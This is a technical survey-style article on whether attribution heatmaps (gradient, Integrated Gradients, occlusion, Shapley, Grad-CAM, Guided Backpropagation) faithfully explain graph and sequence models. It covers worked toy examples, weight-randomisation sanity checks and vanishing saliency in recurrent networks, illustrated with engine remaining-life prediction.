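# Are attribution heatmaps faithful? Gradient, Grad-CAM, perturbation and Shapley explanations of graph and sequence models

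## What does an attribution map claim about a prediction?

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one of its predictions, and scores each element of the input by how much it mattered to that prediction. The full set of scores is an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the input. Most early work used photographs and text. Researchers have since applied the same methods to networks that process graphs or sensor signals, such as engine telemetry and body movement. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network used to reach its output.

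A typical sensor case comes from aircraft maintenance, where the task is to predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL), the number of cycles of operation it has left. The public C-MAPSS data sets come from a NASA simulation of turbofan engines wearing out, and they record each engine's sensors once per cycle. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks for this task. Each network takes the last 30 cycles of readings and returns one number. The training labels are capped at 125 cycles, so every healthy engine is labelled as having 125 left. A heatmap over this input is a grid of scores with a row for each sensor and a column for each cycle. For the three test engines closest to failure, the highest scores fell on five sensors that Nguyen and colleagues connect with the high-pressure compressor. Wear in that compressor is the only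 fault in the data set, so the map looks right, but they present these plots "as illustrations, not as evidence".

Abdullah (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction*. After training a different network on the same simulated engines, Abdullah offers heatmaps from which maintenance engineers can identify the time steps "driving" each prediction. "Driving" has several meanings, and the formula used to compute a heatmap determines which of them it can support.

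### The networks

Three families of network are common for sequences. A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the window one cycle at a time. It combines each cycle's readings with a vector carried over from the previous cycle, and predicts from the final vector. A convolutional network slides short learned filters along the time axis. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a rise over three cycles, and stacked layers combine these into longer patterns. A transformer relates all the cycles to one another directly through attention layers, which replace the vector at each cycle with a weighted average over the whole window. The network computes new weights for each input. Some authors plot these attention weights as a heatmap, as Abdullah does with an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Such a map has one weight per cycle, shared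 by all the sensors, so it cannot distinguish between sensors.

A graph neural network (GNN) works on nodes joined by edges. Every node holds a vector, and in each layer it updates that vector from messages sent by its neighbours. After three layers, a node's vector depends on nodes up to three edges away. Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), in *Choose Your Explanation*, use networks of this kind to classify human movement from skeleton recordings, among them videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy. The nodes are 29 points on the body and the edges are the spatial relations between them. Stripped of refinements, one layer computes

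$$H' = \hat{A} H W,$$

where $H$ has one row per node, $\hat{A}$ is a normalised table of which nodes are neighbours (each node counting as its own neighbour too), and $W$ holds learned weights. Tempel and colleagues add a learned importance for the edges, and convolutions along time. A heatmap for their model scores body points and video frames.

### How the scores come about

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output, here the predicted life in cycles, and $x_i$ for one element of the input, such as the exhaust temperature at cycle 27. The simplest score is the gradient,

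$$G_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves a little and everything else stays put. Its unit is cycles of predicted life per unit of sensor reading. Many published maps show the absolute value, which hides whether a higher reading pushes the prediction up or down.

Input times gradient multiplies each input value by the output's gradient with respect to that input, giving $x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which practitioners have long inspected when a prediction looks odd.

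Both scores fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called gradient saturation. It is likely in the engine task, because a network that has learned to return about 125 for every healthy engine is nearly flat over all of them.

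Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) as the remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 points as typical, and Nguyen and colleagues use 24. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, the terms under the integral sum to the rate of change of $f$ along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

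Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces an input with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$O_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i).$$

One can also occlude a group of inputs at once. Nguyen and colleagues blank three consecutive cycles of one sensor at a time. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the size of the patch matters. On a photograph, only the larger patches made the map focus on the main subject.

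The same paper shows that, with a zero baseline, an occlusion score, like an IG score, equals the input multiplied by an average gradient. For occlusion, the average is taken along a path where only $x_i$ moves from zero to its actual value while the other inputs stay fixed at theirs, whereas for IG all the inputs move from zero together.

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a chosen layer (the grids of activations that its filters produce), weights each map by its average gradient, and sums them. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which features can be added. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes Shapley values as occlusion over a much broader set of patterns. SHAP is the family of methods that estimate them.

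### What the baseline stands for

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, they use a black picture as the baseline. They advise choosing a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output being explained.

A sensor window has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Nguyen and colleagues use zeros after rescaling each channel to average zero over the training engines, so a zero means an average reading rather than a switched-off sensor. Their IG scores divide up the difference between this engine's predicted life and the predicted life of an imaginary engine whose sensors all stayed at their averages for 30 cycles. There is no reason to expect that second prediction to be near zero.

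Abdullah rescales the same kind of data differently, from 0 at the lowest training reading to 1 at the highest. Running IG on that network with a zero baseline would compare the engine with the training minimum of every channel. The minimum is a healthy value for a temperature that rises with wear, but a badly worn one for a pressure that falls with wear. The same setting, "baseline = 0", would therefore make quite different comparisons in the two codebases.

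Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. They compared each DNA sequence with the background frequencies of the four letters or with shuffled copies of itself. They also point out that input times gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

The choice of baseline can change an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients (IG) gives each input 0.5. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second input changes between the baseline and $(1, 1)$. Both calculations are correct, and the model and the prediction are the same in each.

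### Sensitivity, contribution and intervention

Suppose a maintenance engineer hears that the exhaust temperature drove a prediction of 20 remaining cycles. This could mean that a slightly different temperature would have noticeably changed the prediction. The gradient measures this local sensitivity, which is the right quantity for someone worried about a sensor drifting out of calibration.

It could instead be about contribution relative to a baseline, meaning how much of the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction is due to the temperature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an investment model in which capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final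 115,000 came from the first and 10,000 from the second. Gradients and contributions therefore rank the two investments in opposite orders, even though the model is linear.

The third possible meaning is the effect of an intervention, meaning what the output would become if someone set the temperature, or the temperature and other inputs, to stated values and left the rest unchanged. Anyone who can run the network can measure this exactly. An occlusion score is the effect of one such intervention, setting one input or patch to its baseline value. An IG score is a share of a total and in general is not the effect of any single intervention.

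Intervening on the network's input is also different from intervening on the engine. Typing a lower temperature into the data changes the prediction but does not affect the turbine. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant when setting it to different values changes the distribution of the real outcome. Access to the network cannot establish this, because the definition concerns the turbine. Sarpong and Commey regard the confusion of attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses. Causal questions about the network are still legitimate, since it is a mechanism too. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat feature relevance in this way, and distinguish setting an input to a value from observing that it has that value. The distinction matters when sensors are correlated, because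 observing a high temperature also gives information about the pressure, while setting the temperature input does not.

### Two redundant sensors

The gap between these meanings is widest when inputs duplicate each other, as they often do on a machine. Let two sensors each report 1 when a part is hot, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1).$$

Either sensor alone can bring the output to its maximum. The example comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, who used a small network that computes this function. Both sensors now read 1, and the output is 1. At the baseline, $(0, 0)$, the output is 0.

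The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero for both sensors. Their sum is 2, and the function is flat around that value, so a small change in either sensor has no effect. Occlusion solves the one-input saturation problem above, where changing $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but here it also gives zero for both sensors. Setting either one to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so the output stays at 1.

IG follows the diagonal from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Each sensor's gradient is 1 on the first half of that line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 for each. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the sensors can be added. A sensor raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its average is also 0.5. Setting both sensors to the baseline together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

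The product $x_1 x_2$ from Sarpong and Commey, a model in which both sensors have to be on, is a useful comparison. The input and baseline are the same.

| Scores for sensors 1 and 2 | Either sensor suffices: $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | Both sensors needed: $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion, one sensor at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
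| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Drop in output when both go to baseline | 1 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct. Occlusion correctly shows, for both models, whether the prediction would survive the loss of sensor 1. The zeros in the first column do not mean that the model ignores the two sensors, since they are its only inputs. IG and Shapley values don't suggest that the sensors are ignored, but a score of 0.5 could be misread to mean that losing the sensor would halve the output. Losing it actually leaves the output unchanged in one model and removes all of it in the other. The IG maps for the two models are identical, so a reader can't tell from the map which kind of model produced it.

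No other formula of the same type can fully fix this. Ancona and colleagues ask whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They prove that, for the methods they study, including IG and occlusion, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Intuitively, a map has too few scores to describe every possible removal. Two sensors allow three removals (either one, or both), but their map has only two scores. A window of 14 sensors and 30 cycles has 420 cells, so its map has 420 scores for 2^420 − 1 possible removals.

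For a linear model with a zero baseline, input times gradient, IG, occlusion and Shapley values all coincide, and curvature makes them differ. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make this precise for smooth models. If a method satisfies completeness, gives zero to inputs the model never uses, and gives a sum of models the sum of their attributions, its scores equal the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder has a bound that grows with the model's curvature. They conclude from this result that such axioms are too restrictive, and note that there is no consensus on what a correct attribution would be.

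In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, any method that is complete and additive in this sense, including IG and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in networks that people train. They recommend stating the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly, though the two-sensor case needs only one extra run.

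The difference between the methods also appears outside toy functions. Ancona and colleagues compared maps for a network that recognises handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle and occlusion did not. A viewer might prefer the IG map because it is less scattered and highlights a sensible clue, since a zero has no strokes in its middle. When they removed pixels in order of score, following the occlusion ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels following the IG ranking had the larger effect. They suggest this is because no single empty pixel matters much to the network, while the empty region as a whole does.

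### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper treats a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others, and such a claim can be tested.

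Abdullah's evidence for the engine heatmaps shows only that they are plausible. The attention weights are highest on the last five to ten cycles, which fits the physical expectation that late, accelerating wear is the most informative. A picture that always coloured the last ten columns would fit that expectation equally well, even if it were drawn without running the network.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions whose maps highlight punctuation, and would make better decisions. Yet every map would be unfaithful, because the highlighted tokens are chosen at random. They worry most about a judge who sees a convincing heatmap beside a prediction of reoffending and assumes it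 shows the model's actual reasoning.

They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. For sensor data, human judgement is weak even as a test of plausibility. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, observe that a viewer can check a heatmap against a photograph or a sentence, but not against dozens of overlaid signals. They add that knowing which inputs carry information is not enough to tell which ones a model uses, because it may not need all of them. For example, two redundant thermometers are both informative, but a network can learn to use only one.

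An odd-looking map is just as hard to interpret. The method may have misrepresented the model, or the model may be relying on something irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the model and from artefacts of altering the data, so they argued from axioms instead. Nine years later the problem is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which each rest on their own assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

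According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people who use heatmaps as explanations rely on one of those assumptions, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse it, and the redundant sensors violate it. Because some counterexample will always show that a method is not completely faithful, they propose asking how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, we might place some trust in a gradient map of an engine network for worn engines, where the predicted life changes with the readings, but none for healthy ones, where the output stays near 125.

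## Does the map change when the model's learned weights are scrambled?

An attribution map that always colours the last ten cycles would satisfy an engine expert, even if it did not depend on what the network had learned. A simple test for this dependence is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and draw the map again. Whatever the network learned from its training data is in those weights, so a map that stays the same when they change cannot be showing anything learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) built two tests on this idea ("saliency map" is another name for an attribution map). The paper's critics accept the idea but dispute what the results mean.

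### Random weights and random labels

The weight test measures how similar the maps for the same input are before and after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer nearest the output and works down towards the input, with a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. Layer-by-layer randomisation scrambles a single layer and leaves the rest as trained, to identify which layers a map depends on.

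For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network of the same design until it fitted more than 95% of the training set. This network can only memorise the shuffled labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot explain how inputs relate to labels. In the engine task, shuffling the labels would mean giving each 30-cycle window the remaining life of some other window.

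Both tests need a way to measure how similar two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and computed it once with the signs kept and once on absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure came out within about 0.005 of zero.

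Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces cleaner pictures, did not change when the weights were randomised, on any network or data set tested. Nor did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In one example, a network estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray, so its output is a length of time, as in the engine task. Its Guided Backpropagation map looks virtually the same with trained weights and with entirely random ones.

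The results for IG and input times gradient depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception were scrambled, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of IG, replied that their method passes if one tests the signed scores. This is fair, but many published heatmaps show absolute values, which barely change when the weights are scrambled.

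### Maps that copy the input

The failure of Guided Backpropagation has a mechanical explanation. Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\ w_k \cdot x).$$

The gradient is the sum of $v_k w_k$ over the active units, those with $w_k \cdot x > 0$. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, so it sums $\max(0, v_k)\, w_k$ instead. Each active unit's weights overlap positively with the input, so a sum of these weight vectors with no negative coefficients must too, whatever the weights are. With many randomly weighted units, the parts of $w_k$ that do not line up with $x$ average out, and the map becomes a scaled copy of $x$. In the ordinary gradient, the coefficients $v_k$ have both signs, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Adebayo and colleagues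 cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues that also concludes that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers its input.

Convolution adds a second effect, which applies even to the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies the rectifier and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Across a uniform patch, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter therefore produces something like a line drawing of the image. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave pictures strikingly similar to those from some of the attribution methods. On a sensor trace, a short filter sliding along time would mark jumps and turning points in the same way.

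An IG map can look similar after the weights are scrambled because IG multiplies each average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the mean reading, as in the engine networks of Nguyen and colleagues, and random weights make the average gradients equally large for every reading. A reading three standard deviations from the mean then gets, on average, three times the absolute score of a reading one standard deviation away. Because wear pushes an engine's readings away from the mean, an untrained network should produce an IG map that highlights the drifting sensors late in the engine's life, which is the pattern an expert hopes to see.

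Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the multiplier's effect. When they removed it, the SSIM between the maps of the original and the scrambled Inception network fell to almost half. They then repeated the test on BERT, a text transformer they had trained to judge the sentiment of sentences. The median similarity was close to zero once they began scrambling, with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long vector, and a word's score is a sum over that vector, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel.

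IG's success on sentences may not carry over to other sequences, such as sensor data. A sensor window usually enters the network as raw readings, and each cell of the map belongs to a single reading, so no sum obscures the shape of the input. In this respect engine telemetry is more like a photograph than a sentence. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplier, which seems particularly worthwhile for sensors.

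### The method or the task?

A trained network and one with random weights may produce similar maps because of the task, in which case the similarity is not evidence about the attribution method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) describes this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and the images on which the maps are compared. For example, if an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, the trained network should respond to the digit, and the random one might too, since there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps could then be right for both networks.

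They designed tasks that remove the coincidence. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. For an intact digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The map covered both objects before training and only the espresso afterward.

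So Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. This is consistent with the algebra above, which guarantees that the map overlaps with some of the input, but not all of it. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against, though here the correct region was known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld do not conclude that Guided Backpropagation is a good method. Because plain gradients also pass the modified test, Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it is too weak to separate the methods people use in practice.

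The engine data have the same problem as the digits. The sensors that drift are mostly the ones that matter, so a map that copies the input would look like one that reflects what the network learned.

### What scrambling leaves in place

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the procedure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this limits how much a faithful map can change. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ the scrambled upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on some input, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore score that input zero both before and after scrambling, and these shared zeros make the two maps more similar. When Binder and colleagues scrambled everything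 above the twelfth layer of an image network, a lake surface and a patch of grass correctly stayed irrelevant.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one activation in the last intact layer is ten times as large as another, and both feed a unit with random weights. If the large one contributes positively, the small one contributes more only about 3% of the time. A hundred such small activations together would contribute more than the large one about 25% of the time. Both figures follow from a theorem of Binder and colleagues for zero-mean normal weights. Such scrambling changes the output completely, but the input regions that produce the largest activations still dominate it.

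A skip connection, which carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the result, has a stronger effect. Transformers have them around every attention layer. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

$$f(x) = A(x;\theta) + B(x),$$

where $\theta$ are the scrambled weights and $B$ is the part that bypasses them. For any method that gives a sum of models the sum of their maps, the map of $B$ is the same before and after. They scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, and the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated. The map hardly changed either. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in shares, and could therefore separate the two routes. The shares that came through the scrambled layer changed a great deal, while those that came through the skip connection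 did not.

In a forecasting network, the skip connection can run from input to output. Suppose the network predicts a sensor's next value as the last reading plus a learned correction. For a window of three readings, suppose the correction has gradients (0.05, −0.1, 0.1) after training and (−0.1, 0.05, −0.05) with random weights. The skip connection adds 1 to the last entry in both cases, so the full maps are (0.05, −0.1, 1.1) and (−0.1, 0.05, 0.95). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although the learned parts have a similarity of −0.82. The gradient would therefore fail even a full randomisation test, although it is exactly right for both networks. Binder and colleagues suggest subtracting the part that bypasses the scrambled weights before comparing the maps, but this needs a separate analysis for each architecture.

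Graph neural networks have a further fixed component, the graph itself. Take three of the simplified layers $H' = \hat{A} H W$, with no rectifiers, and add up the final node vectors with output weights $v$. The prediction is $\mathbf{1}^\top \hat{A}^3 X W_1 W_2 W_3 v$, where $X$ holds the input features and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Its gradient for feature $j$ of node $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}} = c_i\, u_j, \qquad c = (\hat{A}^3)^\top \mathbf{1}, \quad u = W_1 W_2 W_3 v.$$

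The weights appear only in $u$. Each node's share of the map, $c_i$, depends only on the graph, so scrambling the weights does not change the ranking of nodes by absolute score. The gradient is again correct, because this model weights its nodes by their position in the graph. Real graph networks have rectifiers and often learned edge weights, which weaken the ranking's dependence on the graph but don't necessarily remove it. For a skeleton network like that of Tempel and colleagues, a tester would do better to compare scores across recordings or features than the ranking of body points.

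### Noise gets the best score

The tests measure how dissimilar two maps are, and two samples of noise are among the most dissimilar pairs. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM, whose formula contains the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps. Among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise. Gradients of deep rectifier networks behave much like noise, so they have an advantage on these tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

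This may explain a discrepancy that Binder and colleagues found. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradients, input times gradient and IG in the randomisation test. They did better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 images and recorded how far the output fell. The blurring test is also flawed, because it feeds the network unnatural images, but it at least tests the trained network that people intend to use.

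*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) gives a similar reason for caution. The rank correlation between maps before and after re-initialising a network's last layer was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for both gradients and IG, and 0.49 for occlusion, which leaves out one input at a time. Occlusion did worst of the four, even though it cannot be wrong about the effect it measures.

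Researchers who work on graphs have adopted the test in just the form that is open to this objection. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the rank correlation between the edge scores of a trained network and those of an untrained one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, list the same quantity as a standard metric,

$$SC = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,|\rho(\text{edge scores, trained};\ \text{edge scores, untrained})|\,\big],$$

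averaged over graphs, where lower is better. On large graphs, a method that assigned random numbers to the edges would get an almost perfect score. On small graphs even unrelated rankings correlate by accident. With ten edges, the average of $|\rho|$ for pure noise is about 0.27, so a value of 0.3 there means something quite different from 0.3 on a map with 420 cells, where noise averages about 0.04.

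Sparse maps cause the opposite error. In a graph network with few layers, most nodes are too far away to affect a given output, so most scores are near zero whether the weights are trained or random. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between the two maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which covers weather models, uses Pearson's correlation for this reason. It also compares each map with the input to detect methods that copy it.

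Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes the map at all, not to rank methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to improve how the scrambling test measures change. They scrambled layers from the input upwards, which destroys the strong early activations first. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to chance after one layer was scrambled from either end, but the maps changed faster when scrambling started at the input. Guided Backpropagation maps, which had seemed to barely change when scrambling started at the output, now changed visibly. They also rescaled each map by its root mean square instead of by its extreme values, which vary almost arbitrarily from one method to another.

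Their smoothed test deals with noise by averaging. It adds small random disturbances to the input, computes a map for each of $N$ disturbed copies, and compares the averages:

$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the map of copy $i$ from the trained network, $\hat{e}_i$ is the map from the scrambled one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. They recommend 50 copies. Averaging made the gradient maps look much more alike before and after scrambling, and left Guided Backpropagation almost where it was. The largest gap between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise had flattered the gradient methods, then, but it accounts for a small part of the difference.

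The complexity-based test avoids comparing the two maps cell by cell. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the fraction of scores in bin $b$. Entropy is low when nearly all the scores are about equal and high when they spread over many values. The result is the relative rise after full randomisation:

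$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The assumption is that a faithful map should be more disordered for a random network than for a trained one. Independent noise has the same entropy before and after the weights are scrambled, so it scores about zero and loses its advantage.

Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and image data. No method was best throughout. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random scores, included as a control, did worse than under the original test, as they should. But Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and one form of LRP still ranked slightly below them in some settings, which makes the test hard to use for choosing a method.

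It also misses changes in where the scores are, because its formula uses a histogram, which does not record their positions. If the trained network's map highlights the exhaust temperature and the scrambled network's map highlights the fan speed with the same set of scores, the entropy is unchanged and the result is zero, even though the map has changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues scored the original test and its two revisions from 0 to 1 on whether each gave steady results under tiny disturbances and different results under severe ones. In all 16 settings, one of the revised tests beat the original, sometimes by less than the variation between runs. But every score lay between 0.52 and 0.74, so none of the three tests is very reliable. All ten attribution methods showed some change after randomisation, so they all pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues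 recommend.

### Passing with the wrong answer

A faithful method must be able to produce a different map when the weights are scrambled. For example, one model might return the first of two sensor readings and another the second. A method that ignores the weights would give both models the same map, which can't be right for both. Not every map has to change, however, since the correct maps in the forecasting and graph examples barely do.

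A method can pass this test and still give wrong explanations. Suppose a method computes the gradient but gives each sensor the score of the next one in the list, with the first sensor's score going to the last. For the model $5x_1 + x_2 + 0x_3$, the correct gradient is (5, 1, 0) and the broken map is (1, 0, 5), so the sensor that the model ignores gets the highest score. Scrambling the weights changes the broken map exactly as much as the correct one, because the scores are shifted in the same way before and after scrambling, and rank correlation does not depend on the order in which the sensors are listed. The entropy test does not distinguish the two maps either. The broken method therefore passes with the same score as the gradient on any network where the gradient passes.

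Less artificial methods can also pass for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute input times gradient for every label and keep a pixel only if the chosen label has the most extreme score there. In a random network with $k$ labels, this step removes a given pixel with probability $1 - 1/k$. With 1,000 labels the map goes almost blank, which guarantees a large change. They argue separately that the step leaves reasonable maps for trained networks. The case for the method's accuracy depends on that argument, because a blank map for a random network is not evidence about a trained one. The method also needs competing labels, which an engine network with a single output does not have.

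*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods find plausible structure in random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper proposes testing each finding against explicit alternatives, such as a random network. Rejecting that alternative does not rule out the broken gradient map, however. Ruling it out requires changing the first sensor's reading, then the third's, and recording how the trained network responds.

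## Why do gradient maps miss the relevant readings in sequence models?

Changing a reading and running the network again can give a very different answer from the gradient. In a recurrent network, the gap tends to grow with the age of the reading. If $h_t$ is the state that the network carries over from cycle $t$, and $T$ is the last cycle, the chain rule gives the gradient of the predicted life $f$ as

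$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. In a 30-cycle window, the gradient at cycle 30 contains none of these factors and the gradient at cycle 1 contains 29. If each factor shrinks the gradient to 80% of its size, the gradient at cycle 1 is about 0.0015 times the gradient at cycle 30 ($0.8^{29}$). Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

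### Forgotten, or only far away?

A tiny gradient can correctly show that a reading barely affects the output. Suppose a network's state is a single number, which starts at zero and is also the output. The network computes $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, so it loses a fifth of its state every cycle. A reading of 1 at cycle 1 adds only 0.0015 to the output at cycle 30, so a heatmap that is blank over the early cycles is accurate.

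The second computes $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, which works as a latch. If the first reading is 1 and the rest are 0, the state climbs to about 0.96 and stays there. If the first reading is −1, the state settles at −0.96, and if it is 0, the state stays at 0. The first reading therefore determines the output, yet its gradient is below $10^{-22}$, while the gradient at cycle 30 is 0.08. This is because each further cycle multiplies the gradient by about 0.17 when the state is near 0.96. As a result, the heatmap highlights the last two or three readings, which were all zero, and leaves the first blank.

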